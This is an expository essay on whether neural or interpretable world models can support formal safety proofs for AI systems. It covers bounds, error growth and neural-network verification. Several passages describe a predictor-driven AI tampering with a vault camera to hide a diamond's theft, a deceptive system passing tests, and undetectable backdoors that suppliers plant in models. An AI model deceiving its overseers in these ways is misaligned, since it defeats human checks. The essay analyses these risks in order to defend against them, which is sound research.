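# Learned neural world models and interpretable formal models as bases for safety proofs

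## What does a safety proof need from a world model?

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system's actions will keep the world within stated limits. Engineers already make such arguments for bridges and aircraft, and some AI researchers want the same standard for AI. Any such proof relies on a world model, which is a mathematical description of what may happen next, given the present state and an action. For a bridge, the model is a set of equations that any structural engineer can read. For an AI system that drives a car or runs a power grid, the most accurate model available may be a trained neural network, whose weights people mostly cannot interpret. Whether a proof can rely on such a network, or needs a model whose structure people can inspect, depends on how the proof uses the model.

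### World model, specification, verifier

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the usual account of the world model's role in a safety proof, as one of three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states exactly which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate, a mathematical object that others can check.

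A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the specification is that it never touches the obstacle. In a simple physical world model, full braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second, so it stops after v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 metres. If the controller brakes fully once the gap has shrunk to 30 metres, the verifier can prove that the car stops with 5 metres to spare. The proof covers every approach at that speed that starts more than 30 metres away, including approaches nobody has driven.

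The world model used in a safety proof is separate from any internal model of the world the AI has formed. Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the paper, explained this distinction to the host of The Cognitive Revolution in the podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the host's example of a self-driving car, a large neural network turns camera images into pedal and steering commands. A verifier runs each proposed command forward for a few time steps in a Newtonian model of the surrounding objects, which is separate from the network. If the result violates the specification, the car slows down or pulls over. The network can be opaque because the proof concerns only the commands that pass this check.

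Some properties can be proved without a world model. For example, the controller's code alone is enough to prove that it commands full braking whenever the measured gap is 30 metres or less. But the specification is about where the car ends up, which also depends on the road. On ice, where the brakes manage only 1 m/s², the car needs 200 metres to stop and crashes, while the same controller stops the car in time on a road with better grip. The code is identical in both cases, and so are its commands until braking begins. An argument based only on the code would apply equally to both, so it can't prove that the car stops in time. The proof also needs a premise about tyres and roads, which is already a small world model.

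In general, testing doesn't supply the premise either. Ammann argues in the podcast that testers see a finite set of cases, that a deceptive system might behave well in exactly those cases, and that a powerful system may push the world into conditions nobody tested.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape, objects that the scheme has only moved the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the real world. This description is correct. Even a perfect proof that assumes braking at 8 m/s² guarantees nothing on ice. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. That reply is convincing when the assumption is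 "the brakes deliver 8 m/s²". It is much less convincing when the assumption is a file of weights, which is where the dispute over learned models begins.

### Six levels of world model

The position paper ranks kinds of world models by how much assurance each would give if someone could build it. The car examples below are only illustrations.

- Level 0 has no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world stay buried in the AI system's training data. A driving network that its makers test on the road and then release belongs here.
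- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator: say, a second network that takes the current camera images and a pedal command and predicts the next images.
- Level 2 uses a learned generator of probabilistic causal models, meaning models that state which quantities influence which, and with what probability. People can test the generator by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written, such as the textbook account of friction.
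- Level 3 uses probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full, even if machine learning helped to draft them.
- Level 4 uses models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical law.
- Level 5 drops the world model again, this time because the specification holds in every possible world.

The ice argument rules out level 5 for the car. Level 5 suits properties of pure computation, such as a program halting within a fixed amount of memory whatever its input. Level 4 may be achievable for simple physical things, and Ammann mentions tamper-proof hardware. For richer settings, level 4 is mostly an aspiration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

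Level 0 falls outside the scheme by definition, since there is no world model for a proof to be relative to. At Level 1, a black-box simulator is a world model in the full mathematical sense, and a verifier can take it as its target, so the guarantee keeps its form. In the forum debate on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a defender of the scheme suggested training a black-box model to predict directly every variable that the definition of harm mentions. It would then be easy to check whether the model predicts harm, but the defender added that one might not trust the model very much unless some theorem about learning backed it up.

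A single model can also mix levels. Ammann describes using rigorous physics for the parts that allow it and wider allowances for uncertainty elsewhere. For example, a car's world model could take its braking equation from mechanics and its forecast of a pedestrian's next move from data.

### What the proof demands

The ranking conflates several things a proof needs from its model, and the balance of arguments for and against neural networks differs for each.

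A verifier has to be able to compute with the model. Learned models meet this requirement better than people tend to assume, because a trained network is an exact mathematical object, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Its output is never ambiguous, though its meaning may be obscure. The main difficulty is the network's size. Hand-built models can have a similar problem, since a detailed physical simulation can take so much computation that proving anything about it is hopeless, a worry that a sceptic raised in the same forum debate. The disagreement about computation is therefore about scale and algorithms, and progress on either could settle it.

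Whether people can tell what a model's parts stand for is a separate question from whether a proof about the model is valid. In the braking equation, 8 is the deceleration, and a tyre engineer can say whether 8 is reasonable in the rain. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a learned world model as two maps. The first compresses the history of observations and actions into an internal state z. The second takes z and an action and gives a probability distribution over the next internal state and whatever else the model forecasts, such as observations, rewards and safety costs. The definition doesn't require any component of z to correspond to friction or any other named quantity. A proof about an unreadable z can still be as valid as a proof about metres, provided the specification can somehow be stated in terms of z.

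The remaining requirement is faithfulness, and the two sides mean different things by a good model. Learned models often predict very well on data like their training data, but Wang and colleagues warn that accuracy alone does not establish safety. In their example, which is close to our car, a robot approaches an obstacle that something else hides from view. The model's internal state stops representing the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner picks that path. By the time the error shows, the robot has no room to stop. One such error barely changes the model's average accuracy. Worse, a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to find actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

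Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a model can learn correlations without learning what an intervention would do. For example, people brake hard when they are about to hit something, so hard braking often comes just before a collision in recordings of human drivers. A purely statistical model trained only on those recordings might therefore rate braking as dangerous. A safety proof needs a prediction of what happens if the controller brakes now, with everything else unchanged.

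The sceptic in the forum debate thought a faithful model must cover nearly everything. To approve safe computer code and reject code with a hidden security hole, the world model would have to distinguish the two, which may take almost as much intelligence as the AI being checked has. The defender replied that the model has to predict only the variables in the specification, over the range of outputs the AI can produce, just as engineers prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the earth's climate. The sceptic answered that safety variables can depend on arbitrary intermediate events, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world. Both seem right about their own examples. Stopping distance depends on the weather only through friction, so a bound on friction makes the weather irrelevant, but nobody has a comparable single quantity for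 code with security holes.

### Sound without being exact

Proofs about the real world are possible mainly because a proof can replace an unknown with a bound. A world model is *sound* if, for each state and action, it gives a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. If the model also includes next states that cannot actually occur, it is a *sound over-approximation*.

Soundness carries over from one step to many. If the model's current set of states contains the true state, and the model covers everything that can follow from each state in that set, then its next set contains the next true state. The same argument applies at every later step. The model's reachable set, which is every state the system can get into according to the model, therefore contains every state the real system can reach. The car cannot hit the obstacle if no state in the reachable set touches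 it.

Suppose the engineers don't know the exact deceleration but are confident that it lies between 6 and 8 m/s². The model now allows any stopping distance from 25 to 33.3 metres, so the verifier correctly rejects the rule "brake at 30 metres" and accepts "brake at 35 metres". If the true deceleration is 7 m/s², the proof holds even though the model never predicted that value. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50, which can be accurate without being exact. Such a model can also leave a quantity open without assigning probabilities to its values, which is useful when nobody has grounds for a probability.

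If wet leaves cut the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres and the model was unsound. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions don't hold on the actual road. Widening the range down to 1 m/s² would cover ice, but the car would then have to brake 200 metres before every obstacle, which is safe but nearly useless in a city. Ammann accepts this kind of trade-off in a biological example. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject anything that might let the virus in. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

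Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann's post, called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and informative enough to be useful. That dismissal is too strong for braking on a known class of roads. Another commenter raised human psychology, and nobody in the exchange sketched how to build a sound and useful over-approximation of it. Ammann does not propose the method for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

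Soundness is a relation between a model and the world, so a verifier cannot establish it by examining the model alone. This is true of hand-built models as well as learned ones. The range from 6 to 8 came from measurements on some set of tyres and roads, and a bound on a network's errors would also have to come from measurements. Ammann illustrates good abstraction with a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot plays well enough to beat most people, but the springs have no certified error bound. Ammann proposes a monitor that compares predictions with events and switches to a backup controller when they diverge.

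### How small errors grow

A learned model with an error bound can be made sound by expanding its prediction to include every state within the bound. This is harder over the many steps a proof covers, because each step starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

Write f for the real system's one-step change and g for the model's, with the controller built into both. Assume that the model is never off by more than d in a single step from any state the real system can reach. Assume also that the model's dynamics stretch differences by a factor of at most L, so that two states a distance r apart end up no more than L·r apart one step later. Start both in the same state, and let E(t) be the gap between the real state x and the model's state y after t steps. Then

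|f(x) − g(y)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(y)|, which gives E(t+1) ≤ d + L·E(t).

Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L and adds at most d of new error. Since E(0) = 0, the gap after T steps is at most d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)), which equals d(L^T − 1)/(L − 1) if L ≠ 1 and dT if L = 1.

| Stretching factor L | Bound after 20 steps, with d = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 |
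| 1.1 | 0.57 |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds d/(1 − L) = 0.1, however long the run, but with L = 1.1 it exceeds 1,300 after 100 steps, which is too large for a safety proof to use. An L below 1 is typical of a system that corrects itself, such as a lane-keeping controller that removes a tenth of any deviation at every step.

The braking car has L = 1.1 if a step lasts a tenth of a second and the gap is the larger of the position error in metres and the speed error in metres per second. A speed error of 1 m/s adds 0.1 metres to the position error each step. According to the formula, a model that is right to within 0.01 per step in both quantities could therefore be 0.57 metres out after two seconds of braking. This is pessimistic because speed errors feed into position but position errors don't feed back into speed. Accounting for that reduces the worst case to 0.39 metres. A verifier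 that can use the model's structure gets a tighter bound than one that uses only L.

The proof holds only if the model's error never exceeds d. Machine-learning papers usually report average error on test data, which doesn't bound the error in the one state where the planner exploits a flaw in the model. Finding a trustworthy value for d is a research field in itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a probabilistic counterpart. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance that n steps all go right is (1 − e)^n. For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000 that is 0.37, so a model that is right at 99.9% of steps will more likely than not fail somewhere in the run, which lasts only 100 seconds at ten steps a second. Raising the chance to 0.99 requires an e of about 0.00001. The calculation also assumes that e holds at every step, whatever happened before, so an error rate averaged over dry and icy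 days can't be used for a run on an icy day.

One response is to prove safety over fewer steps at a time. In the black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann describes, a sophisticated controller drives the car and a simple, conservative one stands by. The verifier shows only that for the next two steps the car stays where the simple controller can still stop it safely, not that the sophisticated controller is safe indefinitely. At 20 m/s, the car travels 4 metres in two steps and needs another 25 for an emergency stop, so the sophisticated controller may hold its speed as long as the gap is above 29 metres. This shortens the horizon for the part of the system that is hardest to analyse, but the model of the brakes still has to be right over the 25 steps (2.5 seconds) of the emergency stop.

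## Must people be able to read the model?

The braking model has two variables, a gap in metres and a speed in metres per second, and an engineer can check both with instruments. A neural world model of the same road might pass several hundred numbers from one time step to the next, none of them with a unit or a name. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model, or at least its relevant parts, to be open to audit or to monitoring while the system runs. The case for this rests on four claims: that a specification can refer only to what the model represents in a known way, that readers find false assumptions that tests miss, that an unreadable model may contain hidden behaviour that someone planted, and that making a model readable reduces its accuracy only slightly. There is a serious reply to each claim, and the demand that remains after these replies is narrower than "people must understand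 the whole model".

### Tying the specification to the model

To prove that nobody gets hurt, a verifier needs a mathematical condition on the model's states that holds only when nobody gets hurt. If the model is a network that predicts camera images, the condition could apply to the predicted images or to the network's internal state (its latent variables). Conditions on images are easier to write, but they constrain only what the camera records.

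Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), show how a camera's record can differ from the facts. In their example, an AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record. People rate such videos, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted video would get a good rating. Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would then be accurate, and a proof that the camera will show a diamond on its pedestal would be valid, even though the diamond was gone.

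A predictor can tell what a tampered camera will record only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering. Extracting that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. ARC describes the core of this problem as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The obvious method is to train a second output, the reporter, that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond in the room?". People supply the right answers for scenes simple enough to judge. But two different kinds of reporter would answer correctly on those scenes. A *direct translator* reads the values of the variables that correspond to the diamond. A *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from watching the video. They disagree only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, and nobody can label those cases. Labelling mistakes make the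 problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so matches the training labels better than the direct translator does.

Christiano and colleagues look for ways to make training favour the translator. A penalty on complexity could fail when the predictor is large. It counts against the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size, while the translator grows with the predictor. If the predictor works with atoms, the function from atoms to "diamond" may be very long. A penalty on computing time looks better, since the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and they leave open whether some version of it could succeed. In the worst case, the predictor's internal description has no counterpart to "diamond" at all. These counterexamples are hypothetical, and they accept that real networks may mostly use concepts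 like ours. But the proof would still be valid if the translation were wrong, so a safety case needs some reason to trust the translation.

One reply is to impose names during training instead of looking for them afterwards. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, set two conditions for this. There must be a readout v that turns the internal state z into physical variables, and it must satisfy

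v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)),

where dyn is the network's one-step prediction and dyn_phys is the true physics. In words, stepping the network forward and then reading off the variables must give the same result as reading them first and then applying the physics.

Suppose a network stores z = (gap + speed, gap − speed). Neither number has a name, but half their sum is the gap and half their difference is the speed. With a gap of 40 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, z is (60, 20). With no braking, the gap is 38 metres a tenth of a second later, so the network should produce (58, 18). If it produces (58, 19), the readout gives 38.5 metres and 19.5 m/s, and the second condition fails even though the readout of the starting state was exact.

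The verifier doesn't need a name for each component here. It can replace "the gap is positive" with "the two components add up to more than zero". In general, according to *Physical AI* (2026), changing the latent coordinates doesn't affect the predictions if everything connected to them changes accordingly, so meaningful readouts matter more than a physical name for every coordinate.

*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) trains such readouts from imprecise labels, like those from GPS or radar. The system learns to place each physical variable near the average of samples from a range around its true value. People supply the form of the equations of motion, and training finds the unknown constants, such as the mass of a pole. The tests covered a pole balanced on a cart, a lunar lander game and a small racing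 car, with 60,000 recorded runs for each. Over 30 predicted steps, the best version had much lower error than two standard sequence networks trained on data alone, and in the two simulations it recovered the true constants with little error.

This is encouraging, but the researchers made the imprecise labels by adding noise to true states, and they knew roughly which equations applied. They expect accuracy to fall if the equations omit a significant effect such as tyre slip, and they did not systematically test unfamiliar conditions. The method also needs an independent way to measure each named quantity. Instruments can measure position and speed, but the labels for "the diamond is genuine" would come from people watching the video, and the human simulator would again fit those labels perfectly.

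Even when a model's variables are named, people also need to check that its forecasts use them correctly. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) describes two tests on frozen models. The first checks whether a simple linear readout recovers a physical parameter from the latent state, and the second checks whether the forecasts depend on that parameter as the true dynamics do. Passing one did not guarantee passing the other. A network could therefore encode friction in a readable form and still forecast its effect on braking incorrectly.

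Designers can also leave the latent variables unnamed and learn the specification as well as the model. The controller in *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans from camera images in a latent space, with an allowance for prediction error calibrated on held-out data. Its safety constraint is a learned score that is higher for safer states. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications with neural components for concepts that are hard to define by hand. The proof is then mathematically sound, but it establishes only that a network's score stays acceptable. It does not show that an acceptable score means "no collision", because that depends on the examples used to train the network.

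### What readers catch and what they miss

People who can read a model can question assumptions that testing didn't check. For example, a team could test a braking model all summer and find no errors. If the model gives deceleration as "between 6 and 8 m/s²", a reader can ask whether that range holds on ice, even without data from icy roads. Anyone can also run a neural model on pictures of icy roads, but this only produces another prediction, with no stated range to dispute.

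The argument gets stronger because someone still has to read the theorem even when a machine checks the proof. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says of attacks discovered by AI that even a machine-checked proof is highly sensitive to how its author formulated the theorem, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. A safety certificate holds only relative to a world model, so the theorem's statement includes the model and, if the model is a neural network, all of its weights.

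One reply is that nobody could read a large formal model either. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, calls for software that lets AI agents handle formal models and proofs potentially several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Ammann argues that as proof search grows, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that show human auditors the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

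I read this as a sensible retreat from "someone understands the whole model".

A tyre engineer can judge the friction range without understanding the steering, provided the model represents the two separately and specifies how they interact. Many readers can then together check a model that none of them could check alone. They can't divide an ordinary trained network this way, because each of its features is usually spread over many latent variables.

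The other reply is that a readable model can be wrong without its readers noticing. This has happened in cryptography, even though its methods are mostly public and experts have spent careers attacking them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. Few world models will ever get as much human scrutiny. However, exact mathematics gave the AI systems something to analyse, and the same systems could help to audit formal world models.

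Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. If a model's equations leave out tyre slip, a reader has no incorrect line to fix, although a short list of variables makes it easier to notice that tyre slip is missing.

Monitoring catches some omissions, and it works equally well for equations and networks as long as instruments can check their predictions. But sometimes it catches them too late. Suppose the car starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle and hits ice. A monitor might detect within a tenth of a second that the brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of 8, but by then the car is 28 metres away and needs almost 200 to stop. To prevent that crash, someone would have had to question the friction range beforehand.

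### Planted behaviour

Training is expensive, so a company may well buy its world model from a supplier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can sometimes hide a backdoor that no feasible inspection will find. In the paper's example, a bank orders a network that approves or rejects loans. The network performs normally on everything the bank tries, but the supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to slightly alter any application so that the network approves it.

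The simpler construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. The supplier adds a component that checks insignificant details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. As long as the signature scheme is secure, someone who can only run the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which its answer differs from the original model's. Inspecting the weights might reveal the added component.

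A further construction is hard to detect even with full access to the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers and which train only what comes after it. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling these numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one type of network, this is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another, it is the planted clique problem, finding a hidden, fully connected group in an otherwise random graph.

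Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that these full-access results cover only networks with one hidden layer. Their construction handles deep networks, provided the first layer is random and fixed, the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. If the first layer compresses its input strongly enough, even unlimited computing power barely helps to tell a tampered network from an untampered one. Someone with the secret key can find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. In a world model, such a pair might be a blocked road and a clear one. These results do not show that suppliers can plant such backdoors in large commercial networks trained in the usual ways.

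The results also depend on cryptographic assumptions, which AI has begun to test. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. But the signature-based backdoor can use any secure signature scheme, so it would still be possible if one scheme were broken. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December leave the US post-quantum standards intact.

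A tampered network is a bigger problem for a safety proof when it is the world model than when it is the system being verified. If a verifier proves that no small change to an application can flip a network's loan decision, the network has no backdoor that such a change could trigger, whoever trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such proofs can't always be feasible, because a verifier that reliably certified clean networks would also expose tampered ones. With a world model, the verifier assumes that the network's predictions are true. If the model predicts a clear road in a situation that the supplier chose, the verifier proves that the car is safe on a clear road, and the certificate is correct relative to the model even if the real road is blocked.

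A braking equation with two constants is too small to hide a secret pattern, but a formal model of a million lines could hide one, and programmers have hidden flaws in readable code. The buyer can instead control the training, for instance by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the supplier used them. This works if the supplier provides only computing power, but is much harder if the supplier also provides the expertise.

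People can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three answers are right in about 0.85³ = 61% of attempts, so a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right. An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer for one particular x and y, because the user never enters that pair directly.

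The method also works for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. Its untestable assumptions are about the world, not the model. This limits its use for world models, because someone who knows that the true dynamics are nearly linear could often fit a linear model and read that instead. The method also guarantees only that the repaired model behaves like a clean one with good average accuracy, whereas a safety proof needs a bound on the worst error.

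### Does readability cost accuracy?

If readable models predicted as well as opaque ones, there would be little reason to accept these risks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that they often do. For example, a few rules about age, sex and prior offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin argued more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a large collection of good models is likely to include a readable one. Readable models also help analysts find mistakes in the data, which can improve the next version of the model.

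Rudin objects to explaining a black box afterwards, because an explanation that was right everywhere could replace the black box. Similarly, a safety proof about a readable approximation applies to the original network only if there is a bound on the difference between them.

The argument is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, like age and prior offences. A world model that starts from camera images has to find its variables first, and the evidence for such models is mixed. Mao and colleagues improved long-range prediction by using named variables and known equations. Peper and colleagues replaced one image generator with three smaller ones, each for a physically meaningful part of the picture, to make verification easier. On the cart-pole task, this cut the number of parameters by 28% but raised the average squared image error by 81%. On the lunar lander, it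 cut parameters by 78% and raised the error by 63%. The smaller size alone may explain some of the added error.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that models of human behaviour may face a real trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They doubt that such a model could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that one that was would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They propose that the world model specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

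A readable model's only assumption about pedestrians might be that they move at no more than 3 m/s, a jogging pace, in any direction. A pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could then be in it in half a second. With brakes that deliver at least 6 m/s², a car can stop in that time only from 3 m/s (about 11 km/h) or less, so it must pass the pedestrian no faster than that. An auditor might object that children can run at 6 m/s, which would lower the limit to 1.5 m/s, about walking pace.

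Modelling a large set of pedestrian behaviours keeps the model readable but makes the car drive more slowly. To drive faster, the car needs a smaller set, for example one that assumes people who have seen the car and stepped back will not then walk in front of it. People can debate that assumption if it is written as a rule. If a neural network picks the set instead, the proof needs a bound on how often real pedestrians act outside it.

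### Which parts have to be readable

For a property like "the gap stays above zero", people need to be able to read the gap off the model's state and check it against instruments. They also need to be able to read the limits the proof relies on, such as the friction range, the pedestrian's top speed and the conditions in which the model's error bound holds. The calculation that produces the next state can stay opaque if its error has a trustworthy bound, because the proof uses the bound and not the reasons behind the prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly recommends constraining the latent variables that represent physical quantities relevant to action and leaving appearance to more flexible components. The network that turns images into a gap and a speed would remain unreadable and would need its own error bound.

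This isn't enough for properties that no instrument measures directly, such as "the diamond is genuine" or "the person is unharmed". Proving such a property requires either a reliable translation of the network's internal state into familiar concepts, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, or a model that people build from those concepts. These properties are the strongest reason to want a model whose structure people can audit, but they are also the hardest to model by hand.

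Error measurements are also much less useful if someone hostile may have supplied the model, since that person can choose the rare states where it fails. The buyer then needs to either control the training or use a model whose dynamics are simple enough for people to check in full.

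## Can a prover handle a neural network as its world model?

A trained network is an exact function, so a verifier can prove things about its output even if nobody can interpret its weights. A safety proof covers infinitely many states, too many to run the network on each one, so verifiers compute bounds that hold over a whole region of states at once. This now works well for a single pass through a network of moderate size. Bounding predictions over hundreds of steps is much harder, and harder still when the state has more than a few variables.

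### Bounding a network over a region

Most networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network that computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

for x between −1 and 1. This is the absolute value of x, so the largest possible output is 1. A verifier has to derive a bound from the network's structure.

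The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Each of the two ReLUs lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This interval bound is sound but twice the true maximum, because tracking each neuron separately leaves out the fact that both depend on the same x and can't both be 1 at once.

Linear relaxation keeps that connection by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines in x. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels out, leaving the true maximum of 1. For the lower bound, the verifier can use any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1 for ReLU(x), and any with slope between −1 and 0 for ReLU(−x). Depending on the slopes, the resulting lower bound can be anywhere from −1 to the true minimum of 0, so good verifiers search for the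 best slopes.

Even the best linear relaxation can overestimate a network's maximum output. For x between −1 and 1, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5, which it reaches at x = 0.5 and keeps for larger x. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, and the best linear relaxation of each ReLU gives 0.75.

A mixed-integer encoding closes the gap completely. For each ReLU that could be either on or off in the region, it adds a variable b that must be 0 or 1. If x lies between −1 and 1, then y = ReLU(x) is equivalent to the constraints

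y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ b, y ≤ x + 1 − b.

Setting b = 1 forces y = x, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. An optimiser can then find the exact maximum, but with k undecided neurons it may have to check up to 2^k combinations.

Branch and bound is usually faster. The verifier first computes quick bounds, then splits the problem only where they are too loose. For the pedal function, it can split at x = 0.5. Below that point, the second ReLU is zero and linear relaxation bounds the first by 0.5. Above it, both ReLUs are on, so the output is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together, these cases give the exact bound. In a larger network, the verifier can split an input's range or consider separately the cases where a single neuron is on and off. It continues until it has proved the property on every piece, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

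### What size of network can verifiers manage?

Verification researchers hold a yearly competition to measure how well provers handle neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors (GPUs). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second.

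| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Generator of camera images, with a network that checks them | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Drone dynamics with a neural controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

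Each proof in the first row covers only changes to the pixels of one photograph, so these proofs don't show that verifiers can handle any world model with 138 million parameters. A proof that uses a world model needs bounds for every state the system might get into, and the computation needed to cover those states depends mainly on the number of state variables. If a verifier divides each variable's range into 100 parts, two variables give 10,000 boxes, four give 100 million and six give a trillion.

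Architecture also matters, because the attention layers in transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply varying quantities together and are hard to bound tightly. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of test images correctly, yet the winning tool ran out of time on 77 of the 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so they warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

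The drone benchmark is the closest match to this section's question, because its dynamics are a neural network trained to approximate how a drone moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, and no other tool proved any. The benchmark's network is by far the smallest in the table.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but the networks run on rounded ones, so rounding can affect results very close to the limit. A long-term remedy, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Without such a proof, anyone using the certificate has to trust the verifier's code as well as the world model.

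### From one step to many

A safety proof usually concerns a closed loop, in which the controller chooses an action based on the state, the action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes reachability analysis as checking whether a system can ever get from one state to another, usually an undesirable one. In forward reachability, the verifier starts with a box of states, bounds the controller's actions over that box, bounds the states that could follow, and draws a new box around them. It repeats this for each step. If no box touches an unsafe state, the system is safe from every state in the first box.

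The verifier's bounds are slightly too wide at each step, and the excess accumulates. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre off the centre of its lane, and at every step its controller removes a tenth of the deviation x, so the new deviation is x − 0.1x. With plain intervals, the verifier subtracts a number between −0.1 and 0.1 from a number between −1 and 1, and gets a new bound of 1.1 metres. After 20 steps, its bound is 6.7 metres, while the real car is within about 12 centimetres of the centre, so the verifier would reject a good controller.

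Linear relaxation solves this problem because it represents the action as −0.1x and can compute that 0.9x remains. But a verifier that draws a fresh box after each step still loses the relations between variables. If a controller brakes harder the closer it gets to an obstacle, nearby cars will be slow, while distant ones may be fast. A box around all of these states also includes an unreachable state in which a car is both close and fast, and so crashes. This error comes entirely from the verifier and would occur even with a perfect world model.

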